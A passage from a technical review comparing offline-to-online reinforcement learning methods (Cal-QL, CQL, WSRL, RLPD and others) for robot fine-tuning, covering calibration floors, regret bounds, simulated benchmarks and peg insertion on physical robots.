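The ideal case also assumes that the critic doesn't overrate bad actions, and the floor makes this a little harder to ensure. The floor, V^μ(s), depends only on the state, so it is the same for every action. If the policy samples the sideways push during offline training, the penalty also stops lowering the push's estimate at 0.5, which is 0.2 too high. Practice corrects this quickly, but only after the robot has made some bad pushes and seen what they earn. A run of lucky successes can also make the critic overrate the push. If the push succeeds 30% of the time and its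 estimate is 0.3, four successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.54, and any given four attempts have a 0.8% chance of all succeeding.

### Noisy returns and a leaky floor

V^μ(s) is the average return over everything that could happen after state s, but a recorded episode contains only one outcome. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026) point out in *Rainbow-DemoRL* that no two recorded states are identical in continuous control, so the average has to be estimated from the return of a single episode. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) notes that such estimates have high variance because returns can differ a lot over long episodes.

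The effect of this on the floor is derived from the formula, not from experiments. Suppose half of the recorded attempts from nearly the same state succeed, with a return of 1, and half fail, with a return of 0. The behaviour policy's true value is then 0.5.

| Critic's estimate | Penalty with the exact floor of 0.5 | Penalty on records from successes | Penalty on records from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
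| 0.8 | on | off | on |
| 0.3 | off | off | on |

An estimate of 0.8 should get the full penalty but is penalized only in the failed episodes. An estimate of 0.3 is already below the true floor, but the failed episodes still push it down. A network can't easily give very different values to nearly identical states, so the penalty averages to half strength for any estimate between 0 and 1. In general, the penalty's strength is F(Q), the share of recorded returns that lie below the estimate.

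The single-state formula for CQL then becomes

$$Q(a)=r(a)-\alpha\left(F(Q)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

Take an action worth 0.6 that makes up a fifth of the data and half of the policy's choices. These are the values the critic would learn:

| Penalty weight α | CQL | Cal-QL, exact floor of 0.5 | Cal-QL, returns of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
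| 5 | −6.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The exact floor holds for every α in the table. With noisy returns, a larger α pushes the value further below 0.5, to a minimum of 0, the lowest return on record. This is still much better than CQL's −6.90, but an estimate of 0 ranks the slow press below a sideways push worth 0.3.

If most attempts succeed, the error goes the other way. When nine in ten succeed, the true floor is 0.9, and an estimate of 0.95 gets only a tenth of the penalty it should. The problem is smallest when nearly all attempts from a state end the same way, as in a set of clean demonstrations. It is larger in the peg recordings, which mix good and bad attempts.

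Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect. In the closest test, Nakamoto and colleagues replaced the raw returns on the kitchen tasks with the predictions of a neural network trained on those returns. Such a network learns something close to the average return, which should smooth out the noise. Cal-QL performed about the same, so the noise probably did little harm there. However, the kitchen reward counts up to four completed subtasks, and its returns may vary less than those of a task that either succeeds or fails. The test also didn't add errors of a known size, so it doesn't establish how wrong a reference value can be before Cal-QL performs worse.

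### Results on eleven simulated tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues also ran Cal-QL, IQL and several other methods on the eleven tasks where they fine-tuned CQL. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning. Regret is one minus the average score during fine-tuning, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, so lower regret is better.

| Task | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL | Regret: CQL, IQL, Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
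| Hand turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 | 0.86, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Hand moving a ball | 6 → 69 | 6 → 45 | 3 → 98 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.43 |
| Kitchen, incomplete demonstrations only | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.27 |
| Kitchen, all complete demonstrations | 13 → 34 | 57 → 50 | 22 → 68 | 0.70, 0.53, 0.44 |
| Large maze | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.20 |
| Medium maze | 62 → 98 | 72 → 94 | 54 → 97 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.07 |
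| Pick-and-place from camera images | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 49 → 99 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.11 |
| Average of all eleven | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.22 |

Cal-QL had lower regret than CQL on all eleven tasks. Its score averaged 78 over all of fine-tuning, compared with 59 for CQL and 62 for IQL. Plain SAC, which learned from scratch, finished with an average score of 4, or 23 when it could also train on the recordings.

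About two fifths of Cal-QL's lead over CQL in the final scores comes from the pen task, where CQL collapsed. Without that task, Cal-QL would still be clearly ahead, with an average score of 90 against 77 and a regret of 0.24 against 0.36. The floor didn't consistently improve the starting policy. On the kitchen task with incomplete demonstrations, Cal-QL began 18 points behind CQL and finished 30 points ahead.

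Nakamoto and colleagues also tried to learn more from each step of practice by making 20 updates per step instead of one. This led to overfitting, so they added a group of critics and layer normalisation, which limits the size of a network's internal signals. They took both from RLPD, a method that mixes recordings into online training without pre-training. The combination generally matched or beat RLPD's final performance, with lower regret.

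Cal-QL had no advantage over CQL on simulated running, hopping and walking robots. The recordings for these tasks don't end in a terminal state, so Nakamoto and colleagues estimated the reference value by training another critic on the recorded actions with Bellman backups. Fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's score from 60 to 90 and CQL's from 66 to 96. Cal-QL's regret was lower on only two of the fifteen datasets and averaged 0.17, against CQL's 0.12. The learned reference may have been worse than one based on real returns, or there may have been little unlearning to prevent.

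Independent comparisons have found smaller differences between CQL and Cal-QL. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented both methods in *CORL* and found "no big difference" between them. On six mazes, fine-tuning raised CQL's score from 48 to 96 and Cal-QL's from 53 to 97, though Cal-QL's regret was about a third lower (0.07 against 0.11). On four tasks with the simulated hand, both scored near zero before and after fine-tuning, while ReBRAC rose from 20 to 93.

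Tarasov and colleagues' maze results agree fairly well with those of Nakamoto and colleagues, who also found only modest differences there. The hand results are harder to compare because Tarasov and colleagues used the original recordings, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues used a modified set and cut each recording off at the moment of success. Tarasov and colleagues also say that both methods needed more tuning on the hand tasks. They didn't test the kitchen, where Cal-QL's gains were among the largest, and Nakamoto and colleagues' published code covers only the mazes and the hand.

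Bhatt and colleagues pre-trained simulated robot arms on 5,000 to 10,000 near-expert episodes per task. Of the pre-training methods they compared, CQL(ρ) led to the fastest learning. Plain imitation was a close second, and Cal-QL ranked third or lower. They removed the pessimistic penalty as soon as fine-tuning began, so their comparison evaluates Cal-QL only as a starting point for fine-tuning.

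### Narrow data, varied data and the bounding rate

In the earlier maze experiment, the floor prevented a drop on the scripted controller's narrow recordings but made no difference on varied ones. For both datasets, Nakamoto and colleagues tracked the bounding rate, the share of records where the critic's value is below the reference and the floor is therefore active. On the varied data, this rate was almost always close to zero, so the maximum in the penalty nearly always equaled Q and Cal-QL was nearly the same algorithm as CQL. On the narrow data, the floor was active on many more records.

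A lab could log this number during offline training, before the robot makes any attempts. If it stays near zero, Cal-QL is unlikely to fine-tune differently from CQL.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the critic is accurate. The varied recordings are of runs to random goals in the maze, so presumably few of them reach the goal that the policy has to reach later. Their returns would then be mostly zero, and almost any critic's values are above a floor of zero. Nakamoto and colleagues similarly argue that critics trained on varied data from a poor behaviour policy are probably already calibrated with respect to that policy.

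Noisy returns can also make the rate too high. In the coin-flip example, an estimate of 0.8 is above the true reference value of 0.5, but half of the records would still count as bounded.

### Two sources of regret

Nakamoto and colleagues also analyse how much return Cal-QL can lose during fine-tuning. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy at the start of an attempt, and let π_k and Q_k be the robot's policy and critic in round k of practice. The expected loss in that round is

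$$V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}=\underbrace{\big(V^{*}-\max_a Q_k\big)}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\big(\max_a Q_k-V^{\pi_k}\big)}_{\text{overestimation}}$$

Suppose the best policy is worth 0.9 and the robot's policy 0.8. If the critic's highest value is 0.5, the two parts of the loss are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which sum to 0.1. If the critic's highest value is 0.1, the parts are 0.8 and −0.7, which also sum to 0.1. The critic's value cancels out, so the equation alone gives no reason to prefer either critic.

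Pessimism keeps the overestimation part of the loss at or below zero, because the critic doesn't overestimate the policy. Calibration keeps the miscalibration part at or below V* − V^μ, because the critic's highest value is at least V^μ. With both properties and a reference worth 0.5, the loss is at most 0.4 per round, so the policy is worth at least as much as the reference. If the critic were only pessimistic, its highest value could be 0.1, and the bound on the loss would be 0.8.

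During practice the critic keeps changing and may stop being pessimistic. The full theorem therefore has to bound the overestimation part as well.

### Theorem 6.1 and its idealised setting

With high probability, the regret over K rounds of practice is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{C\,H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|},\ \ K\,(V^{*}-V^{\mu})+H\sqrt{d_{\mu}K\log|\mathcal F|}\Big\}\Big)$$

- H is the number of steps in an attempt.
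- |F| is the number of different critics that training could produce.
- d, the bilinear rank, is roughly the number of independent ways in which the critic's errors can change from one policy to another. d_μ is the same number for calibrated critics, and is at most d.
- C measures how much larger the critic's Bellman errors can be along the best policy's path than on the recordings. It is small when the recordings cover what the best policy does.
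- The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms.

The first branch grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The second branch contains the gap between the best policy and the reference, multiplied by the number of rounds. Song and colleagues had already proved a bound like the first branch for a method with neither pessimism nor calibration. Calibration adds the second branch and can also make C smaller, because the maximum that defines C covers fewer critics.

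The algorithm in the theorem is quite different from the one in the experiments. It has no pre-training and starts with a critic that is zero everywhere. In each round it refits the critic to all the old and new data, then raises every value below the reference to the exact reference value. This hard floor requires a noiseless Q^μ. Instead of using a CQL penalty to make the critic pessimistic, the theorem assumes that no critic the training could produce ever exceeds the best policy's true values. It also assumes as many recorded samples for each step of an attempt as there are rounds of practice, and the algorithm never discards these recordings.

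The published proof has a gap in its last step. The proof sorts the rounds into two kinds, then derives one branch of the bound for when the first kind dominates and the other branch for the remaining cases. This shows only that the regret is below the larger branch, not the smaller. The result looks repairable because the algorithm raises the critic to the reference value in every round, so both limits on the miscalibration part always hold. The bound on the overestimation part doesn't depend on which limit applies, so combining it with both limits gives the minimum, with d in place of d_μ to be safe.

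The bound is also loose. For a peg attempt of 100 steps, with every other quantity set to 1, the first branch is 100√K. An attempt can lose at most 1, so K attempts can lose at most K, and the bound is informative only when 100√K is below K. That requires more than 10,000 attempts, or about 28 hours of movement at ten seconds each, whereas Zhou and colleagues' robot practised for 18 minutes.

### Poor references and bad episodes

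The second branch can grow in proportion to K because a floor doesn't make the policy improve. If the best policy is worth 0.9 and the reference 0.5, the branch allows a policy that never gets better than the reference and so loses 0.4 in every round. Only the first branch requires the robot to learn, and it is weak if the recordings don't cover what the best policy does.

This rough comparison keeps H at 100 and sets C to 5 and the other quantities to 1. The first branch is then 500√K. For the reference worth 0.5, the second branch is 0.4K + 100√K, which is smaller up to a million attempts. After 100,000 attempts, it limits the total loss to about 72,000. With a reference worth 0.1, the limit rises to about 112,000, more than the robot could lose by failing every time. With recordings from a nearly random policy, the floor is close to zero and the second branch guarantees almost nothing.

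Even a strong bound on regret wouldn't protect individual episodes. Suppose a theorem limited the total loss to 50 over 1,000 attempts. A robot that lost 0.05 on each attempt would satisfy it, and so would the earlier policy that fails 50 attempts in a row and then always succeeds. The bound limits only the total loss, not when losses occur or how large each one is. It is also stated in terms of expected returns, and a policy with an expected return of 0.95 in a succeed-or-fail task still fails one attempt in 20 on average. If the best possible policy sometimes fails too, those failures don't count as regret.

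## Which data, penalty and critic to keep during fine-tuning

When fine-tuning begins, a lab has a pre-trained policy, a pre-trained critic, the recorded data, and the penalty used to train the critic. It can keep or discard each of them. Cal-QL keeps all four. Several other methods discard at least one and often learn faster, though some of them risk a larger fall in performance at the start.

### Four ways to begin practice

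Cal-QL changes the least between pre-training and fine-tuning. The robot acts with the pre-trained policy, each batch mixes offline data with newly collected data, and the loss keeps its conservative penalty and the floor that limits how far the penalty can push Q-values down.

On the eleven tasks of Nakamoto and colleagues, keeping CQL's penalty during fine-tuning worked better than dropping it. A lab might drop the penalty because a robot that can act also corrects its own overestimates. The simplest way is to train with CQL and then continue with plain SAC from the same networks, but this lowered the average score from 42 to 29, while CQL with its penalty rose to 71.

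*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critic's values jump sharply at such a switch, most of all for unseen actions, and that the jump makes them inaccurate. This fits how CQL works, because once the penalty is gone, the values of unseen actions drift with whatever the network learns about similar actions.

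Warm-start RL (WSRL), the method of Zhou and colleagues, drops both the penalty and the recordings, but it delays learning for a while:

1. Pre-train a policy and a critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Start with an empty store of data. Let the robot act for 5,000 steps with the policy frozen, and keep those steps. At ten commands a second, this takes a little over eight minutes of movement.
3. Unfreeze the policy and train with ordinary SAC on the stored steps and on new ones as they arrive. Update the critic four times for every new step, and the policy once.
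4. Use ten critics with layer normalisation. For each Bellman target, pick two of the ten at random and take the lower value.

WSRL remains mildly pessimistic because it takes the lower of two values. In the mazes, however, Zhou and colleagues use the highest of the ten targets and suspect that these tasks need more optimism.

RLPD does no pre-training, so its policy and critics start with random weights. Half of each batch comes from the recordings. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested otherwise resembles WSRL, with ten critics, layer normalisation and four critic updates per step. Comparing the two therefore helps weigh keeping only the pre-trained networks, as WSRL does, against keeping only the recordings, as RLPD does.

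| Procedure | Pre-trained networks | Recordings during practice | Penalty during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | kept | a quarter or half of each batch | kept |
| CQL, then SAC | kept | kept or dropped | dropped |
| WSRL | kept | dropped | dropped |
| RLPD | none | half of each batch | none |

### Removing one part of WSRL at a time

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on simulated mazes, kitchen tasks and hand tasks. When no method kept the recordings during fine-tuning, WSRL clearly beat CQL, IQL and Cal-QL on seven tasks. WSRL also usually learned faster than Cal-QL and RLPD when those two kept the recordings, even when Cal-QL used the same ten critics and four updates per step. RLPD learned faster than Cal-QL on three tasks even though it started untrained, so Cal-QL evidently lost much of the benefit of its earlier training during fine-tuning.

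The same paper also reports tests with parts of WSRL removed or replaced, again only in simulation. In three environments, performance without the 5,000 frozen steps was worse or varied much more between runs. On a large maze, the critic's values also fell far too low and its error on the old recordings grew, as in the downward spiral.

The warm-up could help simply because it gives the networks more data to learn from. Training draws four batches of 256 records, or 1,024 samples, for every new step. With only 100 stored steps, it would reuse each one about ten times per new step, which risks overfitting, whereas with 5,100 it would reuse each one about once every five new steps.

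But when Zhou and colleagues filled the replay buffer with random actions instead of data from the frozen policy, they saw almost no benefit on two kitchen tasks. They conclude that the kind of data matters. The frozen policy mostly visits states like those in the recordings, where the critic's values are less pessimistic, so the Bellman targets are better.

As a substitute, 5,000 recorded steps drawn at random from the old data worked about as well on the hand tasks, slightly worse in the kitchen and much worse in the mazes. A random sample of maze data comes mostly from places the robot no longer needs to visit. Keeping the whole dataset gave WSRL no advantage on average and slightly slowed its later learning.

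The length of the warm-up also matters. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability or a worse final policy, while 20,000 steps slowed improvement on one kitchen task. Zhou and colleagues used 5,000 steps everywhere else and tried no other lengths.

Cal-QL, which keeps the penalty, learned much more slowly than SAC when both had the same pre-trained networks and the same warm-up. Dropping the penalty did cause the earlier fall from 42 to 29, but there CQL was followed by SAC with no warm-up, and SAC started from values without Cal-QL's floor. The extra critics probably explain less of the difference between the two results. Adding them and layer normalisation to CQL, IQL and Cal-QL helped greatly in the mazes when no recordings were available, but not much elsewhere. So the penalty seems to be worth dropping only if something else protects the critic during the first few thousand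 steps.

WSRL needs a reasonable policy to start from. In the kitchen environment, it learned much more slowly when the policy began with random weights. On a task where a hand moves a ball, pre-training with Cal-QL gave a success rate near zero, and WSRL never learned the task. On the kitchen task with complete demonstrations, Cal-QL reached about 15%, compared with 71% for IQL, and WSRL again did poorly when it started from Cal-QL. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bad initialisation can even hurt, because long training may leave a network less able to learn new things.

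### When the recordings are better than the policy

RLPD beats WSRL by a wide margin on the ball-moving task, but WSRL does better on a large maze. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simple rule for such cases, based on comparing the pre-trained policy's average return with that of the recordings.

- If the policy is clearly better, protect the policy, either with a warm-up or by keeping the offline penalty.
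- If the recordings are clearly better, keep training on them, perhaps after resetting the networks to random weights.
- If the two are about equal, the choice should make little difference.

The test of this rule covered 63 settings, which combined 21 pairs of task and dataset with three kinds of pre-training (Cal-QL, ReBRAC and plain imitation). Each experiment had ten runs. Agents pre-trained with Cal-QL switched to SAC for fine-tuning. In every setting, the test compared the better of two methods that protect the policy with the better of two that rely on the recordings.

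| Outcome of fine-tuning | Policy better | About equal | Recordings better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Relying on the recordings won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite of what happened in three. In the other 15, either the rule predicted a winner and there was no clear difference, or it predicted a tie and one side won. Always predicting a win for the policy would have been right in 27 settings. The rule did worst where the policy and the recordings were about equal, with two correct predictions out of eight, but the average gap between the two sides was below 0.1 in six of those eight settings.

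These experiments also compared the penalty with the warm-up. The warm-up beat the penalty in 27 of the 32 settings where the policy was better than the recordings. The penalty won in the other five, where the policy was already close to optimal. Resetting the networks beat continuing from the pre-trained ones in 13 of the 23 settings where the recordings were better. Resetting the policy and critic and training them on half old and half new data is close to RLPD.

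The rule would be harder for a lab to use than it looks from these counts. They are based on the better of two methods on each side, chosen after the results were known, but a lab has to choose beforehand. The lab also has to measure the policy's success rate on the robot. If the policy succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, the lab still can't tell whether it is better than recordings that succeed 60% of the time.

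The critic's estimates are a poor substitute for returns measured in trials. When *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* sorted the settings by learned Q-values instead of returns, prediction accuracy fell from 71% to 51%, and the share of opposite predictions rose from 5% to 30%.

### Whether the pre-trained critic helps

The rule covers the policy and its critic together. WSRL's tests kept the pre-trained policy but started the critics from random weights. This slowed learning in the mazes but made little difference in the kitchen and hand tasks.

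Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the broader maze data. The hand datasets consist of 25 human demonstrations and attempts by a policy that imitates them, so they contain few alternatives for a critic to compare.

They also tried critics from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL on three kitchen tasks and found almost no difference between them. The pre-trained critic added little on these tasks, so the type of critic could hardly have mattered there. The result is therefore little evidence about whether pessimism in pre-training matters. The mazes would be a better test.

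Dong and colleagues question whether a lab should pre-train the critic at all. They used six simulated manipulation tasks, including lifting a block, placing a can in a bin and fitting a nut onto a square peg. For each task, they trained a policy by imitation on 10 to 100 demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with either a critic pre-trained on the same data or a randomly initialized one. In both cases, the demonstrations made up half of each batch during fine-tuning.

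The pre-trained critic gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the advantage disappeared with more practice. Results were similar with 20 updates per step, and with RLPD as the fine-tuning algorithm.

They blame the mismatch between offline and online critics described earlier. Before practice began, they tried three ways of pushing the offline policy towards higher-value actions. None improved final performance or brought the critic's ranking of actions closer to that of a critic trained online.

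None of these experiments used a conservative penalty. The pre-training loss was the ordinary squared Bellman error, and none of the three variants added a CQL or Cal-QL term. The results therefore don't show how a conservative critic would have performed.

The general argument applies to CQL and Cal-QL because their critics also estimate the value of a policy that fine-tuning will replace. A conservative critic's values are also on the wrong scale, which Cal-QL only partly corrects. But two features of the experiments make a random critic look safer than it would be in SAC.

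The fine-tuning algorithm, EXPO, draws eight actions from the imitation policy, makes a slightly adjusted version of each, and takes the action with the highest Q. With a random critic, this amounts to picking one of several sensible actions at random. SAC's actor has no such restriction, so if its critic is random, the first updates can push the policy towards any action.

The other factor is the data. The block, can and nut recordings contain only successful demonstrations, so a critic trained on them never learns to recognize failure. The peg recordings mix good and bad attempts, which should make them more informative for a critic. The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because both papers find little benefit from a critic trained on narrow data, and only Zhou and colleagues tested broad data.

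### More varied practice data for a new critic

Dong and colleagues propose an alternative called Initialization via Policy Ensemble. It trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations, runs each one, and begins fine-tuning with the pooled attempts. With no extra policies, this is essentially WSRL's warm-up.

A single imitation policy makes nearly the same movement every time it reaches a given state, so a critic trained on its attempts can learn how good the state is but has almost no other actions to compare. The extra policies, trained from different random initializations or on different parts of the data, make slightly different movements, which gives the critic more actions to compare.

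On average, this method performed 1.26 times as well as fine-tuning with a pre-trained critic, and it also beat fine-tuning with a random critic. The methods compared had the same number of added attempts, between 20 and 200 depending on the task, so the gain doesn't come simply from more practice. With the number of attempts fixed, results generally improved as the number of policies grew, and five worked best. But the paper reports only three runs per setting, and each extra policy means running another untested policy on the robot.

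Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, also start practice with a new critic. They train the policy by imitation alone during the long offline stage. Before the robot acts, they create a critic and train it on the recordings for 10,000 steps, which is about 0.5% of all training and takes around 30 seconds on one graphics processor. So the method does pre-train a critic, despite its name, and fine-tuning could become unstable without this pre-training.

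They added this change to four algorithms based on flow policies, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. On a puzzle task, one of the algorithms finished at about 70% success, compared with less than 40% for the usual procedure. The change also clearly improved results on a task with three cubes. On three tasks with human demonstrations, results were mostly similar to those of the usual procedure.

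These gains seem to contradict WSRL's finding because they came on large, varied datasets of one million to 100 million steps, where a pre-trained critic should be most useful. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the many failed or poor attempts in such data. Backups carry the low returns of those attempts to earlier steps, so a critic can become too pessimistic even without an explicit penalty. In one of their three-cube runs, the old critic's average value stayed low during practice, while the new critic's rose quickly.

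However, most of the comparisons change both the critic and the policy. In three of the four algorithms, the usual offline stage trains the policy partly on the critic's values, while the new version trains it only by imitation, so the gain could come from the different policy. The fourth algorithm, QC, trains its policy by imitation in both versions, so it isolates the critic's effect better. Its gains were smaller and appeared mainly on two of the five task families with large datasets. They are some evidence against long critic training, at least for critics without a penalty.

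Li and colleagues also built a 16-state grid world in which a new critic's values were closer to the truth than the old critic's. They deliberately gave the recordings misleading values, so this example shows that an old critic can be a handicap, but not how often this happens. None of the four algorithms uses CQL's or Cal-QL's penalty, so these results don't show how useful a conservative critic is.

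### Rebuilding a pessimistic critic

A lab that has already trained a policy with CQL could keep that policy and replace only the critic. Luo and colleagues do this in three stages.

The first step is to retrain the critic on the recordings with ordinary Bellman backups, which removes the pessimism. This assumes that the offline policy stays close enough to the data for the new critic to be reasonably accurate. When the new critic was used on its own, though, performance fell sharply at the start and never recovered, with both SAC and TD3. The critic wrongly valued some actions above those the policy had learned to choose, and the policy shifted toward them.

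The second stage removes such errors by making the critic agree with the policy. In the SAC version, the target for each action becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=\min\Big(Q(s,\dot a)-\lambda\big[\log\pi_{\text{off}}(\dot a|s)-\log\pi_{\text{off}}(a|s)\big],\ Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Here ȧ is the offline policy's most likely action and λ is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The value of ȧ doesn't change. Every other action's value is capped, with a lower cap for actions the policy is less likely to choose.

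In the earlier peg table, the critic valued pressing slowly at 0.58, wiggling at 0.52 and the fast slide at 0.80. Suppose the policy chooses these commands 70%, 20% and 5% of the time, and λ is 0.1. The ceiling for the fast slide is 0.58 − 0.1 × log(0.70/0.05), so its value falls to about 0.32. Wiggling falls to about 0.45. Pressing slowly now has the highest value, so training with the critic no longer moves the policy away from it.

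This alignment works only as well as the offline policy does. If the fast slide were the best command, the aligned critic would not rank it first until the robot learned this through practice. In the earlier example with swapped rewards, too large an α made CQL rank the worse action first, and the new critic would start with the same wrong ranking.

During practice, a third component keeps the policy close to the best version found so far. Luo and colleagues found that version by evaluating the policy every 1,000 steps, or 100 times in a typical run of 100,000 steps. On a robot, each evaluation would need a separate set of attempts.

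With all three parts, the method improved steadily on simulated walking and running tasks. In one small maze, the SAC version finished behind Cal-QL, rising from 92.8 to 93.6 while Cal-QL rose from 80.8 to 97.0. In a second small maze, it finished ahead, rising from 43.8 to 79.8 while Cal-QL rose from 23.8 to 71.2.

The unaligned critic collapsed, but a new critic did no such harm to the four algorithms pre-trained without one, partly because imitation constrains their actions. Three keep an imitation term in the policy's loss throughout practice, and the fourth only chooses among actions from an imitation policy. Plain SAC has neither constraint, so an inaccurate critic can take its policy much further from the data.

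The strength of an imitation term can vary from state to state. In *State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xiao and colleagues keep it only in states where the critic rates the current policy's action at least as high as both an earlier reference policy's action and the state's average value. Elsewhere, the policy follows the critic alone. On medium-quality hopping data, this raised the score from 60 to 111. From the same starting score, Cal-QL reached 98 and the TD3 version of the rebuilt critic reached 105. But the method is unreliable on very poor data, and on random walking data its score fell from 4.2 to 0.2.

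### Choosing among several pre-trained policies

So far, the lab has had one policy to fine-tune. It may instead have a dozen, trained with different algorithms and settings, and no good way to tell from the recordings which will improve most. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) treats this as a question of how to allocate a fixed amount of practice.

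Each simulated task had 16 candidate policies, trained with AWAC, IQL, Cal-QL and ReBRAC at two learning rates and two batch sizes each. Each round used 4,000 steps to fine-tune one policy and 1,000 to evaluate it, so the budget of one million steps allowed 200 rounds to divide among the candidates.

After trying every candidate, the method repeats the following steps:

1. Fit a straight line to each policy's most recent evaluations, and extend it a few rounds ahead to get a forecast f.
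2. Calculate the forecast's uncertainty u from how much the evaluations scatter around the line.
3. With v* as the best score so far, choose the policy with the smallest (v* − f)/u, meaning the one that needs the least luck to beat that score.
4. Fine-tune and evaluate the chosen policy for one round.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. One policy has a forecast of 0.66 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has a forecast of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The gap between the best score and the forecast, divided by the uncertainty, is 2.0 for the first policy and about 1.3 for the second. The second policy has the smaller ratio, so it gets the next round even though its forecast is much lower.

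| How the budget was used | Average score |
|---|---|
| One random policy, no fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| The best pre-trained policy, no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| All practice on one random policy | 64.3 |
| Equal practice for all 16 | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

On this scale, 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is the best policy that fine-tuning any of the 16 could have produced. Selection helped most where policies needed long practice before they improved. On the hopping tasks it averaged 87, compared with 53 for practising with a single policy and 34 for equal shares. On easier tasks, equal shares did almost as well. Selection did poorly when no policy showed early signs of improvement, as on some swimming runs.

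The budget of one million steps is large for a physical robot, which would have to move for almost 28 hours at ten commands a second. Each simulated task also had one fixed starting state, whereas a peg robot has to start from many positions.

Bozkurt and colleagues measure regret as the gap between the best policy found and the best available one. The regret used for Cal-QL instead adds up what the robot loses during practice. A run can fail for hours and still have almost no regret by the first measure if it finds one excellent policy.

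### How each choice affects the risk of a drop

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* measures the drop as the gap between the lowest performance during fine-tuning and the average of the starting policy or the recordings, whichever is higher. If the policy starts at 0.65, the recordings average 0.50 and performance dips to 0.30, the drop is 0.35. The paper measures the capacity to improve as the best performance minus the worst. A policy that dips to 0.30 and then reaches 1.00 scores 0.70, while one reset to zero that later reaches 1.00 scores 1.00, only because it fell further. A lab that wants to avoid failures should therefore look at the drop separately.

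Keeping the penalty reduces the early drop in performance but limits later improvement. Keeping the recordings as well gave the most stable fine-tuning in that study. Keeping both makes sense when the policy is already nearly good enough. The penalty is less dependable without the recordings, since Cal-QL's performance on kitchen-partial still dropped when Zhou and colleagues removed them.

Dropping the penalty with no other protection is the riskiest option for a policy that already works, judging by CQL followed by SAC. A warm-up reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The policy can't get worse during the 5,000 steps when it is frozen, but its performance under WSRL still tends to dip briefly once learning starts.

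The recordings are the better protection when they contain more successful behaviour than the policy has learned. They keep the critic accurate on that behaviour, but adaptation to new data is slower. RLPD has no pre-trained policy to lose, but the robot has to act with a poor one at first. Suppose a lab has a policy that succeeds 65% of the time. If WSRL's success rate dips to 30% for 20 attempts, the lab can expect about seven fewer successes than if it had left the policy alone. If RLPD fails its first 100 attempts, the lab can expect 65 fewer.

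Replacing the critic is risky when the policy can choose any action with a high Q-value, as the collapse of the unaligned critic showed. The risk is smaller when the policy stays near the demonstrations or when the new critic is first aligned with the policy.

Active selection protects the final result, because the lab can go back to the best policy it has evaluated. Active selection may still increase failures during fine-tuning, because the selection rule favours policies whose recent scores vary a lot. A policy that swings between success and failure can therefore get more practice than one that is steady and slightly better.

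## Results on physical robots

Most comparisons of what to keep during fine-tuning come from simulation, where a failed attempt has no physical consequences. On a physical arm, a bad push can break a part or trip the robot's safety stop, and a person often has to put the objects back between attempts. Experiments on physical arms are therefore small. They also tend to use several protections at once, which makes it hard to tell how much a conservative critic contributed.

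Early systems used CQL and Cal-QL fairly directly. *Pre-Training for Robots* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used CQL to train a WidowX, a small low-cost arm, on a large existing dataset recorded in toy kitchens. The arm then learned new tasks from as few as ten demonstrations. *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboFuME, which used Cal-QL and let the robot practise with little human help. A vision-language model judged whether each attempt had worked, and performance improved in as little as three hours of practice.

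### Peg insertion against a robot without pre-training

Zhou and colleagues pre-trained a peg-insertion policy using Cal-QL with a fixed α of 5. Practice for 18 minutes without the old recordings then raised its successes in 20 trials from 13 to 20. The warm-up with the frozen policy took 11 of those minutes, and learning took the other seven.

They compared this with SERL, which trained on the same recordings during practice but had no pre-trained networks. After 50 minutes, SERL succeeded in none of 20 trials. The arm often drifted to positions outside the recordings and stopped there, or hovered over the frame without starting to insert the peg.

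Pre-training clearly helped on this task, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the pre-trained policy and the pre-trained critic, because SERL had neither. It also can't isolate the effect of the conservative penalty, since no robot practised with a critic pre-trained without one. Fifty minutes may also have been too short for SERL, which Zhou and colleagues mention needs over an hour to learn this task without human help.

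### Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model

The peg policy was a fairly small network. Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pre-trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters and produces each action as a sequence of discrete tokens, the way a language model produces text.

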